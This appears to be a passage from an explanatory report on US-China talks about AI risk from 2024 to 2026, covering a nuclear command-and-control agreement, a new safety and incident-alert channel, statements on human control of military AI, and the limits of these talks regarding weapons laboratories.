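American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Switzerland in May 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites attendees who said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the discussion to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two governments nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

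Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue between their governments. China's foreign ministry confirmed this in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Later that month, the two presidents agreed in Washington to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

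On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that under the plan, the US and China will warn each other directly of serious incidents. He also expects them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The accounts are compatible, but only the American one mentions a specific military commitment.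 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that in late November the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls still unresolved.

Distrust remains a serious obstacle. Before the US midterm elections, the commentator Chen told Asia Times that Trump's friendliness was a tactic and that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious after the vote. The new chip rule came about two weeks after the elections, which fits his prediction, though Washington had been tightening chip controls for years. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Binding limits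 therefore look unlikely while he is president.

The talks also leave out most of what weapons laboratories do. The two governments have discussed accidents, the testing of commercial models and human control over military decisions, but they have announced nothing about using AI to design weapons. An alert channel could help if a military AI system malfunctioned and the other side mistook the result for an attack. But secret progress in a laboratory isn't an incident, so neither government would have to report it to the other.
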